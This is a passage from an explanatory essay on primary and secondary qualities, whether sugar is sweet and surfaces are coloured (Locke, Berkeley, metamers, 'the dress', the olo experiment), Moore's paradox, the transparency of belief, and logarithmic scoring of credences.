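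John Locke gave the distinction its usual terms in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). *Primary qualities* are those that a body keeps whatever happens to it, such as solidity, size, shape and motion or rest. If someone keeps dividing a grain of wheat, every piece still has them. A *secondary quality* is a power of a body to cause a sensation in us that resembles nothing in the body. Locke's examples are colours, sounds, smells and tastes. A ball looks round and is round, but on his view nothing in sugar resembles its sweet taste. Sugar has only particles whose primary qualities produce that taste.

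Locke's best example is manna, the sweet dried sap of certain ash trees, which people took as a laxative. A piece of manna can taste sweet and then cause stomach pains. Everyone agrees that the pain is not in the manna. Locke saw no reason to treat the sweetness differently, since the manna's particles cause both, the sweetness by acting on the tongue and the pain by acting on the gut. He added that pounding an almond changes its taste, although a pestle can only rearrange the almond's parts.

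The comparison with sickness is a good argument against the view that the sensation of sweetness is in the jar. But manna really is a laxative, even in a jar. Similarly, chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts harmless to people, and a vet who says so is stating a fact about chocolate. Locke defines a secondary quality as a power in the object, but he sometimes uses the same word for both the power and the sensation. When he says that sweetness is not really in manna, he can only mean the sensation.

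### Berkeley's mite

George Berkeley thought that Locke had not gone far enough. Berkeley believed that physical objects consist of ideas in minds, with no matter behind them. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he considered the common argument that sweetness must be in the mind, because sweet food can taste bitter to someone with a fever although the food has not changed. He replied that shape and size also vary with the observer, so the same argument should show that they are in the mind too. In his *Three Dialogues* (1713), he added that a mite must see its own foot as a thing of some size, while a person can barely see it at all.

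This is a good objection to the argument from variation, which doesn't show that size exists only in the mind. Berkeley admitted in the *Principles* that the argument shows only that we can't tell by our senses which size is the true one. Likewise, differences in how cats, hummingbirds and people with a fever taste things don't by themselves show whether sweetness is in the sugar or in the taster.

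The way people explain these differences gives Locke's distinction better support. A coin looks smaller from across a room and oval from the side, and anyone who knows its real size and shape can calculate how it will look from any position. Measuring it with a ruler or running a finger round the edge confirms its size. So the explanation of how big a thing looks includes how big it is. The explanation of why aspartame tastes sweet to people but does not attract hummingbirds concerns the shapes of molecules and receptors, and includes sweetness only as the result.

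Berkeley could answer that reading a ruler is one more perception. That is true, but it raises a doubt about every belief about the outside world and gives no particular reason to treat shape like taste. He also argued that nobody can imagine a body with a shape but no colour or other sensed quality, so shape must be in the mind along with them. This argument has the same weakness as Galileo's argument from imagination, and it also confuses understanding a shape with picturing it. Wang and colleagues published the coordinates of the receptor's atoms, which describe its shape without giving it a colour or a feel.

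Berkeley had a stronger argument when he asked how an idea could resemble anything except another idea. The experience of seeing a ball is not round. Korzybski's notion of similar structure helps here, because a map can show a country's towns in the right order without looking like the country. Similarly, someone looking at a ball sees its parts in much the same arrangement as they have in the ball. Taste shares a little structure with its objects too, since a stronger sugar solution usually tastes sweeter. But this correspondence fails across different substances. Molecule for molecule, the plant protein thaumatin is about 100,000 times as sweet as sucrose, but it does not have 100,000 times as much of any shared ingredient.

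### What "sugar is sweet" could mean

Most people who say "sugar is sweet" have probably never considered what sugar is like apart from any taster, and they can use the sentence perfectly well without an answer. Someone who agrees with Galileo might still call it false, because they take it to mean that sugar itself has the quality people experience when they taste it, and no grain of sugar has that. This reading assumes that ordinary speakers are making a claim about sugar apart from any taster. It also makes "salt is sweet" no worse than "sugar is sweet", although a cook who believed that salt is sweet would ruin a cake.

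On a second reading, which follows Locke's definition, the sentence means that sugar has the power to cause a sweet sensation in normal human tasters under ordinary conditions. This makes it true, even of sugar in a sealed packet. It is still true though cats can't taste sweetness, because the definition covers only human tasters. Eating miracle fruit first makes a lemon taste sweet, and gymnema keeps sugar from tasting sweet, but neither changes whether the food is sweet, because these are not ordinary conditions.

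The difficulty is in the word "normal". People differ in the genes for the two halves of the receptor, and *TAS1R2/TAS1R3 Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms Affect Sweet Taste Receptor Activation by Sweeteners* links such differences to how strongly the receptor responds. The weakest sucrose solution that people can detect also varies with age. These differences don't matter for a spoonful of sugar, but they can leave no definite answer about whether a very weak solution is sweet. If everyone started eating miracle fruit before every meal, lemons would taste sweet to normal people under ordinary conditions, although the lemons had not changed. A supporter of this reading can accept that lemons would have become sweet, much as a hotel on the left is on the right for drivers coming the other way. The other option is to define "normal" by how people are now, in which case lemons would still be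 sour.

On a third reading, sweetness is a chemical property that human tasting happens to detect. People could recognise water long before they knew it was H₂O, and they may have been detecting some chemical feature of sugar in the same way. But sucrose, cyclamate and brazzein have no suitable feature in common except that they activate the human sweet receptor. A defender can say that sweetness is the capacity to activate that receptor. This is close to Locke's power, but the two would differ if surgeons connected everyone's sweet receptors to the nerve fibres for bitterness. Sugar would then taste bitter to everybody, yet on the chemical reading it would still be sweet, which seems wrong. The receptor is also found in the gut and the pancreas, where sugar can activate it without being tasted.

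The second reading best describes what people usually mean, but all three are compatible with the distinction between map and territory because each separates the sensation from the sugar. The distinction rules out the belief that sweetness, just as people taste it, is in the grains regardless of who or what tastes them. Someone who believed this would expect a cat to taste the sweetness too.

The sensation of sweetness is therefore not in the sugar, and the claim that sugar has only chemical properties is right on that point. But the claim goes further than the evidence if it means that sugar isn't sweet, because sugar's chemical properties give it the power to activate a human receptor, just as manna's give it the power to upset a stomach. The claim also overstates the brain's role. Cats can't taste sugar because their tongues lack a protein, and miraculin makes acid act like a sweetener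 on cells in a dish, with no brain involved. Much of the separation of sweet from sour happens on the tongue, before a signal reaches the brain. The brain is still needed for the sensation, and no experiment on receptors explains why activity in particular nerve fibres feels the way it does.

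## Whether surfaces are coloured in themselves

Colours seem to belong to the surfaces of things. A tomato looks red in much the same way as it looks round. Many colour scientists think this impression is wrong. In *Color realism and color science* (2003), the philosophers Byrne and Hilbert suggest that the most popular opinion among colour scientists may be that no physical object is coloured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) quotes the psychologist Stephen Palmer, who noted that people think grass looks green because it is green, and called such beliefs "fundamentally mistaken".

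### Surface, light and eye

Visible light ranges in wavelength from about 400 nanometres, which looks violet, to about 700, which looks red. The share of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength is its *reflectance*. A ripe tomato reflects much of the long-wavelength light that falls on it and absorbs most of the rest. Its reflectance stays the same in a dark cupboard, because reflectance is the share of light the surface would reflect if any reached it.

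The light that enters the eye depends on both the surface and the lighting. If a surface sends 40 units of blue light to the eye, it may be reflecting 80 per cent of 50 units or 40 per cent of 100. To see what colour the surface is, a viewer has to allow for the light falling on it. People do this without noticing, so a white shirt looks white in yellowish candlelight and in the bluish shade of a tree. Scientists call this ability *colour constancy*. It sometimes fails, as when new clothes look a different colour at home than they did in the shop.

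Colour vision depends on three types of cone cell in the eye. S, M and L cones respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths, but their ranges overlap. A cone responds more strongly when it absorbs more light, but once the light is absorbed, its wavelength makes no further difference. The eye therefore reduces the whole spectrum of light from each point in a scene to three totals.

Physically different lights can produce the same three totals. Light at 577 nanometres looks pure yellow, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* notes that a mixture of light at 540 and 670 nanometres can look exactly the same. Two lights or surfaces that differ physically but look alike are *metamers*. A computer screen has no yellow light, so it relies on metamers and shows a lemon by mixing red and green.

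The next table gives an example with two surfaces. It uses invented numbers and divides the spectrum into only four bands, but the cones' sensitivities overlap roughly as they do in a real eye.

| | Blue light | Green light | Yellow light | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface A reflects | 10% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Surface B reflects | 10% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Sensitivity of S cones | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
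| Sensitivity of M cones | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Sensitivity of L cones | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Suppose a white light sends one unit of each band to both surfaces. To find the response of the L cones, multiply their sensitivity in each band by the share of light reflected, and add the results:

L response to A = 4 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.0

L response to B = 4 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.7 = 6.0

The M cones give 4.4 and the S cones give 0.8 for both surfaces, so A and B look the same yellow. If a lamp gives off twice as much red light, the L response rises to 6.4 for A and 7.4 for B, while the other responses stay the same. B then looks more orange than A, although neither surface has changed.

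### Blue and black, or white and gold

In February 2015, Cecilia Bleasdale photographed a dress in an English shop as dusk was falling. After the photograph appeared online, some people saw a blue dress with black lace, while others looking at the same screen saw a white dress with gold lace.

Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015), in *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by ‘the dress’ photograph*, asked 1,401 people to fill in the blanks in "this is a ___ and ___ dress". Of these, 57 per cent answered blue and black, 30 per cent white and gold, and 11 per cent blue and brown. The 313 people who had never seen the picture before answered much like the rest. Participants also picked out matching colours from a full range, and their choices differed in the same way, so they weren't just using different words for the same experience. The pixels that show the dress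 are, by themselves, blue and brown.

The leading explanation is that viewers make different assumptions about the lighting. Bluish pixels could come from a white dress in bluish shadow or from a blue dress in yellowish indoor light. Viewers can't tell from the photograph which light fell on the dress, so their visual systems assume one. Those who take the light to be bluish discount some of the blue and see white and gold, while those who take it to be yellowish see blue and black.

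Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, tested this with online surveys of 8,084 people in 2015 and 5,333 a year later. People who thought the dress was in shadow were more likely to have seen white and gold, by roughly 20 percentage points in the first survey and 40 in the second. People who thought it was lit by daylight were also more likely to have seen white and gold than those who thought the light was artificial. Wallisch predicted that self-described "larks", who rise early and so see more daylight, would see white and gold more often than "owls", who stay up late under electric lamps, and they did.

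In Wallisch's surveys, unlike the earlier one, most people reported white and gold. One likely reason is that he asked what they saw the first time, and most people whose view later changed went from white and gold to blue and black. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues also showed the picture at about a third of its original size, and found that more people reported white and gold when it was larger.

Surveys like Wallisch's can't establish that people make an assumption about the lighting before they see the colours. Someone who sees a white dress in a bluish picture might conclude afterwards that it was in shadow. *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"* (Witzel, Racey and O'Regan, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment with the same limitation. In it, 31 people matched the colours of the dress and of the light they thought was falling on it, and the bluer the light they chose, the less blue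 they saw in the dress. But in a second experiment, the researchers suggested one kind of lighting or the other before people saw the photograph, and this influenced which colours people saw. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues pasted the dress into scenes with clearly bluish or yellowish light, and most people then saw the colours predicted from the lighting.

It is less clear why people assume different lighting. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues suggest that it depends on the light each person is used to, as Wallisch's results for larks and owls would indicate. Witzel and colleagues think viewers may interpret this one scene differently, without any lasting difference in how they see colour. The eye itself may also play a part. *Blue-Black or White-Gold* describes a study in which people with more yellow pigment in the retina were more likely to see white and gold, though Wallisch considers the effect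 modest. Feitosa-Santana, Lutze and colleagues gave 52 people standard tests of colour vision and still saw no complete explanation (*Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests*, 2018).

People saw different colours in the same picture of the dress, but this doesn't show that colours are in the mind. The dress in the shop was blue and black. People who saw white and gold had guessed wrongly about the lighting, and could have found this out by going to look at the dress. The case supports the more limited conclusion that seeing a colour involves interpreting light and can therefore go wrong.

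### A colour that no surface can show

M cones respond to a range of wavelengths between those of S and L cones, and the ranges overlap so much that ordinary light never stimulates M cones alone. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, got round this by aiming laser light at individual cones.

The team first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each participant's eye and identified each cone's type. The eye is never quite still, so the equipment tracked its movements with infrared light while sending about 100,000 tiny doses of laser light a second to the chosen cones. The participant saw a square that appeared less than twice as wide as the full moon, slightly to one side of where they were looking.

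When the laser targeted only M cones, participants saw an extraordinarily intense blue-green, which the team named "olo". To test whether it lay outside the normal range, participants tried to match it with light of almost a single wavelength, the most vivid blue-green that anyone can ordinarily see. Every participant had to dilute olo with white light before the two matched. They also rated olo's intensity at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the comparison light.

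Only five people took part, and three of them had co-written the paper, but none of them knew which trials were controls. In the control trials, the equipment deliberately shifted each dose of light by two cones, and participants saw the laser's ordinary colour instead of the new one. Even in the real trials, the team estimates that about two-thirds of the light the cones absorbed went to neighbours of the intended targets, so no one has yet seen what M cones alone would produce.

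One of the lasers gives off light that normally looks green. The team could make people see this light as orange, yellow, green or blue-green by changing which cones received it. The colour a person sees therefore depends on the pattern of cone responses, whatever light produces that pattern.

Even so, olo doesn't show that tomatoes are colourless. Pressing on a closed eyelid can make people see patches of light where there are none, but this is no reason to think lamps don't shine. An unusual way of producing an experience can't show that there is nothing to see in normal cases.

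### Two viewers and one green

A less dramatic kind of disagreement makes more trouble for the idea that colours belong to surfaces. Suppose Ann and Ben both pass the usual tests of colour vision and look at a green paint chip in the same daylight. Ann sees a pure green, with no hint of blue or yellow. Ben sees a slightly bluish green. Differences of this size are common, and the philosophers C. L. Hardin and Jonathan Cohen have used them to argue against the ordinary view:

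1. The chip looks pure green to Ann and bluish green to Ben, and both are normal viewers in good conditions.
2. Nothing can be both pure green and bluish green all over.
3. There is no non-arbitrary reason to think that Ann is right rather than Ben, or the other way round.
4. Therefore the chip has neither colour in itself. Either it has no colour, or it has a colour only relative to a viewer.

The evidence for the first step is good. Wayne Wright has questioned the special status that researchers give to pure red, yellow, green and blue, arguing that other colours don't depend on these four. But people also differ in ways that don't depend on what counts as a pure colour. Suppose the cones in the earlier table are Ann's, and Ben's differ only in that his L cones have a sensitivity of 3 to red light instead of 2. In white light, surfaces A and B look the same to Ann. For Ben, the L response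 is 6.2 to A and 6.7 to B, so B looks slightly more orange.

The first step limits how much the argument can prove. Ann and Ben disagree about the chip's exact shade, but both see it as green, and normal viewers would agree that a ripe tomato is red. Their disagreement therefore casts doubt only on exact shades. Extending the argument to broad colours requires viewers who differ more, such as other animals, many of which have quite different kinds of colour vision. Edward Averill provides another example with a thought experiment in which human eyes change so that some things that now look yellow look red, while the rest still look yellow. The things themselves stay physically the same.

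Mark Kalderon and Vivian Mizrahi reject the second step. They think a surface has many colours at once and different viewers see different ones, so Ann and Ben could both be right. Keith Allen, who defends an ordinary realist view, accepts this at least for differences between species. The proposal avoids choosing between viewers, but pure green and bluish green seem to exclude each other by their nature. A pluralist can say that they exclude each other only for one kind of viewer. The colours are then still in the surface, but we have to mention viewers to explain why they seem incompatible.

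To resist the third step, someone would need a reason to favour one viewer. Going by the majority doesn't work well, because the majority could change without any change in the chip. The ability to notice differences doesn't favour either viewer overall. Ben can tell A from B, which really are different surfaces, but other pairs look the same to Ben and different to Ann. Instruments don't help much either. A ruler can settle a dispute about a coin's size, but even with a detailed measurement of the chip's reflectance, someone still has to decide which reflectances count as pure green.

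The argument is weakest where it concludes that neither Ann nor Ben is right. We have no reason to prefer one view to the other, but one of them may still be seeing the chip's true shade, even if nobody can find out which. Berkeley admitted a similar gap in arguments about size. Still, a shade that nobody can identify by looking, measuring or reasoning would be a strange sort of colour. The argument gives a good reason to doubt that surfaces have exact shades in themselves, but doesn't prove that they lack them.

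### Four accounts of colour

Philosophers have responded with several theories of what colours are. The next table applies four of them to the paint chip.

| Theory | What a colour is | Who is right about the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflectance theory | A type of reflectance | At most one of them |
| Relational theory | A relation between a surface, a viewer and the conditions | Both |
| Simple theory | A simple quality of the surface | At most one, unless surfaces can have several colours |
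| Error theory | A simple quality that nothing has | Neither |

Byrne and Hilbert defend the reflectance theory. On this theory, scientists can measure colour, a lemon keeps its colour in the dark, and things look much the same colour in different lights because colour vision tracks reflectance. The colour scientist Funt (2003), in *Imprecise Color Constancy versus Color Realism*, replies that it is far from clear that human vision can track reflectance accurately enough.

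Metamers present a more basic problem. Surfaces A and B are the same yellow in white light but have very different reflectances, so yellow can't be one particular pattern of reflected light. Byrne and Hilbert say yellow is a type that includes many patterns. Critics object that nothing unites these patterns except their effect on human eyes, so the theory still defines colour partly by the viewer. This objection isn't decisive. Only a creature with hands would sort stones by whether they fit in one hand, yet a stone's size doesn't depend on hands. Similarly, human eyes might explain why we group reflectances as we do, even though each surface has its reflectance regardless of us. But Ann's and Ben's eyes would group reflectances slightly differently, and defenders of the theory need to explain whose grouping fixes the exact shades.

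The theory also has to explain why orange is more like red than like blue, since reflectances don't obviously resemble one another in that way. Byrne and Hilbert answer that we see orange as partly reddish and partly yellowish, and that each part corresponds to a tendency of the surface to affect the cones in certain proportions. The objection usually relies on pure colours, so Wright's doubts about them would weaken it, but Byrne and Hilbert's answer relies on pure colours too.

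Cohen's relational theory accounts for the disagreement by denying that anything is simply green. On his view, the chip in this daylight is pure green for Ann and bluish green for Ben. These facts don't conflict, just as a hotel can be on the left for one driver and on the right for another. The theory is related to Locke's account of colours as powers to cause sensations in normal viewers, but Cohen drops the word "normal" and so doesn't have to say which viewers are normal.

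The theory makes it hard to be wrong about a colour. Roberts (2013) observes in *Parsing the rainbow* that Cohen's view implies, roughly, that if something looks red, it is red. For someone who saw the dress in the photograph as white and gold, it was white and gold in those conditions, yet most people would say that this viewer was mistaken. Cohen can reply that when people ask about the colour of a dress, they usually mean its colour for most viewers in good light, which someone can get wrong from a photograph. Colin McGinn objects on different grounds that colours, like shapes, look as though they are entirely on the surface, not stretched between the surface and the viewer. But being on the left is relational too, and a hotel on the left doesn't look as if it stands in a relation to anyone. We may be bad at telling from an experience whether the property we see is relational.

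According to the simple theory, colours are just as they look. On this view, red is a quality of a tomato's surface, distinct from the surface's reflectance and from any effect on viewers, and a person with normal sight knows what it is by seeing it. Philosophers who hold this view, including John Campbell, Peter Hacker and Allen, point out that ordinary talk about colour works very well. Their main difficulty is that light, reflectance and cones seem to explain fully why a tomato looks red, so it is unclear what the extra quality does.

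Hacker compares colour to solidity. Physicists can explain why a table is solid by describing its molecules, but a cup on it still stays up because the table is solid. Allen similarly argues that a tomato's redness and its microscopic structure can both cause someone to see red, at different levels of explanation. But the comparison with solidity is incomplete. An account of molecules explains why ice is solid and water is not, whereas no one has a similar account of why a particular reflectance should go with the simple quality of redness rather than another quality or none.

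Error theorists agree with the simple theory about what colours would be, but deny that anything has them. Adam Pautz compares being reddish to being a unicorn, and describes the brain as "a kind of 'partial virtual reality machine'" that adds colours to objects. Paul Boghossian and David Velleman defend a related view, that people see qualities of their own visual field as qualities of things outside. This is the mind projection fallacy in vision, except that it happens in the experience itself, before any reasoning. Error theorists don't have to posit an extra quality in the tomato, and they treat Ann and Ben alike by holding that both are wrong.

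The error theory also implies that everyone is wrong about the colour of everything. On this view, "lemons are yellow" is no truer than "lemons are blue", although someone who believed the second would have trouble finding lemons in a shop. Some error theorists reply that we should go on speaking as if things were coloured, because doing so is useful even if nothing has a colour. Chess is just as easy to play with red and yellow pieces as with black and white ones, since the players only need to tell the two sides apart. Kathleen Akins and Martin Hahn argue that colour vision is useful largely because it picks up contrasts of this kind. But the success of colour talk also supports a less drastic explanation, that "yellow" names whatever lemons and butter have in common that lets us recognise them. Cohen thinks we should accept the error theory only if every other theory has failed.

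### What colour science leaves open

All four theories are compatible with the facts about light, reflectance and cones. Their supporters can agree about exactly what happens when Ann looks at the chip and still disagree about whether the chip is green, because they disagree about which of the things involved, if any, the word "green" stands for.

A scientist might reply that we shouldn't suppose anything is coloured, because we can explain why people see colours without supposing it. Roberts (2014) argues in *Open your eyes*, a thesis that defends a version of the simple theory, that this is too quick. We can also explain why people see tables by describing arrangements of particles without mentioning tables, but few people conclude that there are no tables. Roberts adds that nobody can discover that nothing is coloured without first knowing what being coloured would involve. Palmer denied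 only that objects are coloured "in anything like the way we experience them", which leaves open whether they are coloured in some other way.

Likewise, the olo experiment revealed something new about the eye, but it doesn't show that any of these theories of colour is wrong. A reflectance theorist can call olo an illusion, since no surface could have the colour that participants seemed to see. An error theorist can call it one more illusion among many. Cohen could say that the square really was olo for those participants under those conditions.

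Experiments can still rule out particular versions of these theories. Metamers refute the popular idea that each colour is a single wavelength of light. If animals saw the same colours as we do, the argument from variation would be weaker. Evidence about ordinary usage might also help, because each theory tries to say what people mean by colour words. Zed Adams and Nat Hansen reviewed experiments that tested whether people think of colours as relative to viewers. The participants split about equally, and Adams and Hansen concluded that there is no single common-sense view of colour.

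### "Just red, or blue"

Yudkowsky often warns against treating features of the mind as features of things, but he seems to do this himself in Read the Sequences' *Qualitatively Confused*. At the end of a passage separating beliefs from reality, he writes of things themselves that "they're just red, or blue, or weighing 20 pounds, or whatever". By the standards of Galileo, or of the colour scientists who think nothing is coloured, this looks like a clear case of projection.

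The phrase "just red, or blue" is more reasonable in context. Yudkowsky is discussing someone who is 70 per cent sure that snow is white. He distinguishes the person's credence of 0.7 from its accuracy, which he measures as the base-2 logarithm of the credence given to whatever is actually the case. The score is log₂ 0.7, or about −0.51, if snow is white, and log₂ 0.3, or about −1.74, if it isn't. A perfect score is zero. The snow itself has neither a credence nor a score. It is either white or not, and the same is true of other things and their colours. This holds however we define colour, as long as a thing's colour doesn't depend on how sure anyone is of it.

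His example of weight suggests a fuller defence of the sentence. An object that weighs 20 pounds on Earth weighs a little over 3 pounds on the Moon, because weight depends on gravity as well as on the object. People are still right to say that a suitcase weighs 20 pounds without adding "on Earth", because everyone assumes that is what they mean. Someone who calls a tomato red can likewise take human eyes and ordinary light for granted. The statement is then true even when nobody is looking at the tomato, whether redness is a type of reflectance that human eyes pick out or a power to look red to most people.

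The sentence would be a mistake if it meant that the quality people experience when they see red is on the tomato's skin, independently of any observer. Only the simple theory supports that reading, and that theory has the most trouble explaining what such a quality would do. The sentence would also be harder to defend if it named an exact shade. A paint chip can simply be green, but when Ann calls it pure green and Ben calls it bluish, there may be no further fact about which it is.

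## Why a belief looks like a fact to the person who holds it

"Snow is white" is a claim about snow, and it would be true even if nobody had ever seen any. Someone who says "I believe that snow is white" is describing their own belief, and could be right even if snow were green. The two sentences can seem to mean the same thing to a person who is certain that snow is white, because that person is equally willing to say either one.

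The difference between a belief and reality is obvious when the believer is someone else. Ann can find out what Ben believes about snow by asking him, and what colour snow is by going outside. In the terms Yudkowsky uses in *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Ann judges whether Ben's belief is true by comparing her map of Ben's map with her own map of the territory, and the two may differ. When she judges her own belief, she compares her map of her own map with her map of the territory. These nearly always agree, because people are usually right about what they believe. If Ann says "I believe that snow is white, and that's true", the last three words add almost nothing.

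### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that people sound absurd when they describe a gap between the facts and their own present beliefs. His example, from 1942, was "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". The sentence isn't a contradiction, though, because someone could have gone to the pictures without believing that they did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* points out that "Snow is white but I don't believe it" stops sounding absurd if the speaker changes the person or the tense. Ann can say that snow is white but Ben doesn't believe it. Ben can later say that snow was white but he didn't believe it. He can even say now, "If snow is white and I don't believe it, someone has misled me."

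The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Someone who says "Snow is white, but I don't believe it" therefore contradicts themselves by denying a belief they have just conveyed, even though the sentence itself is not contradictory. The problem also arises in silent thought, because if Ben accepted the whole sentence, he would believe that snow is white and also believe that he doesn't believe it.

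People cannot reasonably recognise a particular belief as mistaken while they still hold it. Polar bears have black skin under their fur, but suppose Ben thinks it is white. If Ann shows him good evidence that he is wrong and it persuades him, he stops making the mistake. No evidence can reasonably persuade him that he is making it now. The encyclopedia calls a truth of this kind a blindspot for the person concerned, and stresses that even a perfect reasoner would have blindspots. Ben can still believe that he is wrong about something, just as an author can sensibly write in a preface that the book must contain errors while believing each statement in it.

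Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about grammar, in a remark that Yudkowsky discusses on Read the Sequences. If a language had a verb meaning "to believe falsely", he wrote, nobody would have a use for its first-person present tense. Turkish has a verb close to this. According to *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding*, *düşünmek* means "to think" and *sanmak* means "to think falsely". Turkish speakers do use the first-person present, *sanırım*, but it means little more than "I suppose".

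Treating a belief as a fact can also seem to justify ignoring evidence. If snow is white, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading, so someone who knows that snow is white might as well dismiss all such evidence in advance. Saul Kripke presented this puzzle in a 1972 lecture. The encyclopedia illustrates it with someone who parks a car in a car park and later hears from a reliable colleague that a car just like it has been towed. By this reasoning, the owner should dismiss the colleague's report, then a call from the towing company, and finally the empty parking space.

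Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge, so the owner may have known where the car was before Doug spoke but not afterwards. The same answer works for credences. The owner can be right that contrary evidence will be misleading if the car is still there, but Doug's report should lower the owner's credence that the car is there.

### Finding a belief by looking at the world

Gareth Evans gave another reason why it is hard to separate one's own beliefs from facts. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he imagined being asked whether he thought there was going to be a third world war. He would answer by considering the same things as if he had been asked whether there *will* be one. He would think about armies and alliances, not his own mind. Philosophers call this the *transparency of belief*, because a person seems to look straight through the belief to whatever it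 is about.

One possible objection to Evans is that people who ask "Do you think there will be a war?" usually want to know about the war. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020) grants that nobody would normally hear this as a question about the mind, but considers a reply on Evans's behalf, that a person can answer by thinking about the world even when the question really is psychological, as it might be in a survey of opinions.

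Alex Byrne turned Evans's observation into a rule: "If p, believe that you believe that p." Suppose Ann looks out of the window, sees white flakes and judges that it is snowing. Following the rule, she concludes that she believes it is snowing. If the flakes are ash from a fire, she is wrong about the weather but still right about her belief. The rule is therefore a very reliable way for her to learn what she believes, but it doesn't help her notice when the belief is false.

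Philosophers disagree about why this method gives people knowledge of their own minds. *Looking Without to See Within* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes a dilemma for Byrne. If Ann reasons from "snow is white" to "I believe that snow is white", her premise doesn't support her conclusion, since snow was white before she was born. Matthew Boyle calls such an inference "mad". If she reasons instead from the fact that she has accepted that snow is white, she must already know her own mind.

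Richard Moran argues that people often decide what they believe rather than discover it. A customer with a menu answers the question "What will I have for dinner?" by choosing, whereas a guest at a dinner party has to find out what the host is cooking. On Moran's view, Ann is like the customer because she forms her belief that snow is white by deciding that the evidence favours it. Critics reply that this doesn't explain how she *knows* she believes it.

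Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, objects that looking at the world to find out what you believe can create a belief instead of revealing one. If someone asks Ann whether she believes that it is raining, and she has no opinion yet, she may look out of the window and form one. Her answer then describes what she believes now, not what she believed when she was asked. Gertler compares this to answering "Are your toes wiggling?" by wiggling them.

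People have to rely on stored information to find out what they already believe. Most would say at once that there are no bicycles on the moon, though few have ever thought about it. They work it out from what they know about astronauts and gravity. Gertler argues that such people are looking inward at stored information, even though they are thinking about the moon. This way of identifying beliefs can also miss settled habits of mind. Someone who looks at the accident figures may conclude that flying is safe and sincerely report believing it, but still refuse to board a plane.

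These objections limit what Evans's method can explain, but they don't undermine his description of how people usually answer. When Ann asks herself what she believes about snow, she thinks of the whiteness of snow, not of a representation of it that might be wrong.

### Looking through an experience

Someone looking at a painting of a unicorn can attend to the pattern of paint that makes it a picture of a unicorn. But when she looks at a tree, Harman (1990) argues, she is not aware of any "mental paint" that makes her experience an experience of a tree. She notices only the tree, including how it looks from where she is standing. Moore made a similar point in 1903, in a passage that Tye quotes. He wrote that when we try to examine the sensation of blue, we see only the blue, as if the sensation were "diaphanous".

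This is the *transparency of experience*. It concerns what people can notice when they attend to what they are seeing, whereas Evans was explaining how they know what they believe. In a dark room in July, Ann can report her belief about snow without seeing any. One could also accept Evans's claim and reject Harman's, which has attracted more counterexamples. *Seeing through Transparency* (Bordini, 2022) lists afterimages and blurred vision among them. When a short-sighted person takes off their glasses, a tree looks blurred, but the blur seems to them to be a feature of their experience rather than of the tree.

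Some philosophers have therefore weakened the claim. Amy Kind distinguishes the view that attending directly to an experience is impossible from the view that it is merely difficult. Matthew Soteriou thinks people can notice some features of the experience itself, such as the boundaries of the visual field, but only while attending to the things they see.

Beliefs and experiences can mislead even when they are transparent in either sense. Some people saw the blue and black dress in the photograph as white and gold, and they saw those colours as belonging to the dress. A driver watching the road may not notice that the windscreen is tinted, but the tint still changes how the road looks. Failing to notice a representation is no evidence that it is accurate or that it doesn't exist. This leaves open whether an experience can still justify a belief.

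### Giving the belief a number

Yudkowsky blames much of the confusion on treating belief as all or nothing, and proposes using probabilities instead. If Ann is the person in his example who is 70 per cent sure that snow is white, she can use his logarithmic score to keep four things apart:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| The fact | Snow is white, or it is not |
| Ann's credence that snow is white | 0.7 |
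| The accuracy of that credence | log₂ 0.7 ≈ −0.51 bits if snow is white; log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74 bits if it is not |
| Ann's credence that her credence is 0.7 | Close to 1 |

Ann doesn't know which accuracy score she has earned, because she doesn't know for certain what colour snow is. But she can work out the score she should expect on average:

expected score = 0.7 × (−0.51) + 0.3 × (−1.74) ≈ −0.88 bits

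She will score better than −0.88 on this belief if snow is white, and worse if it isn't. She can be much more certain of her own credence than of the colour of snow. If she is 99 per cent sure that her credence is 0.7, and she is right, her belief about it scores log₂ 0.99, or about −0.01.

Now suppose Ann is completely certain. Her credence that snow is white and her credence that she believes it are both 1, and she expects a perfect score of 0, so these numbers no longer distinguish her belief from the fact. She also no longer allows for being mistaken. When her credence was 0.7, she gave a credence of 0.3 to snow's not being white, but now she gives that possibility none.

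Logarithmic scoring also rewards honesty. If Ann's real credence is 0.7, she gets her best expected score, about −0.88, by reporting 0.7. If she reports 0.9, her expected score is 0.7 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.1, or about −1.10. If she reports 0.5, she is sure to score −1.

We can learn little about Ann's judgement from one score, but many scores can reveal a pattern. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.7 to each of a hundred claims. If 70 of them are true, her average score is −0.88, as she expected. If only 60 are true, her average is −1.00, which suggests that she was overconfident.

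Yudkowsky adds that people are wrong to call "snow is white, with 70 per cent probability" true. It may be true that Ann has this credence, but the credence itself is only more or less accurate. Someone who calls it true is treating the probability as a property of snow, as people do when they think a covered coin is half heads.

The remedy works best for people who already have some doubt. A person who is wrongly certain will write down a probability of 1 and score minus infinity, without any warning beforehand. Yudkowsky says only that he hopes numbers will make people less likely to confuse map and territory. Psychologists have studied how often people confuse the two, beginning with young children.

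### Children and other people's mistakes

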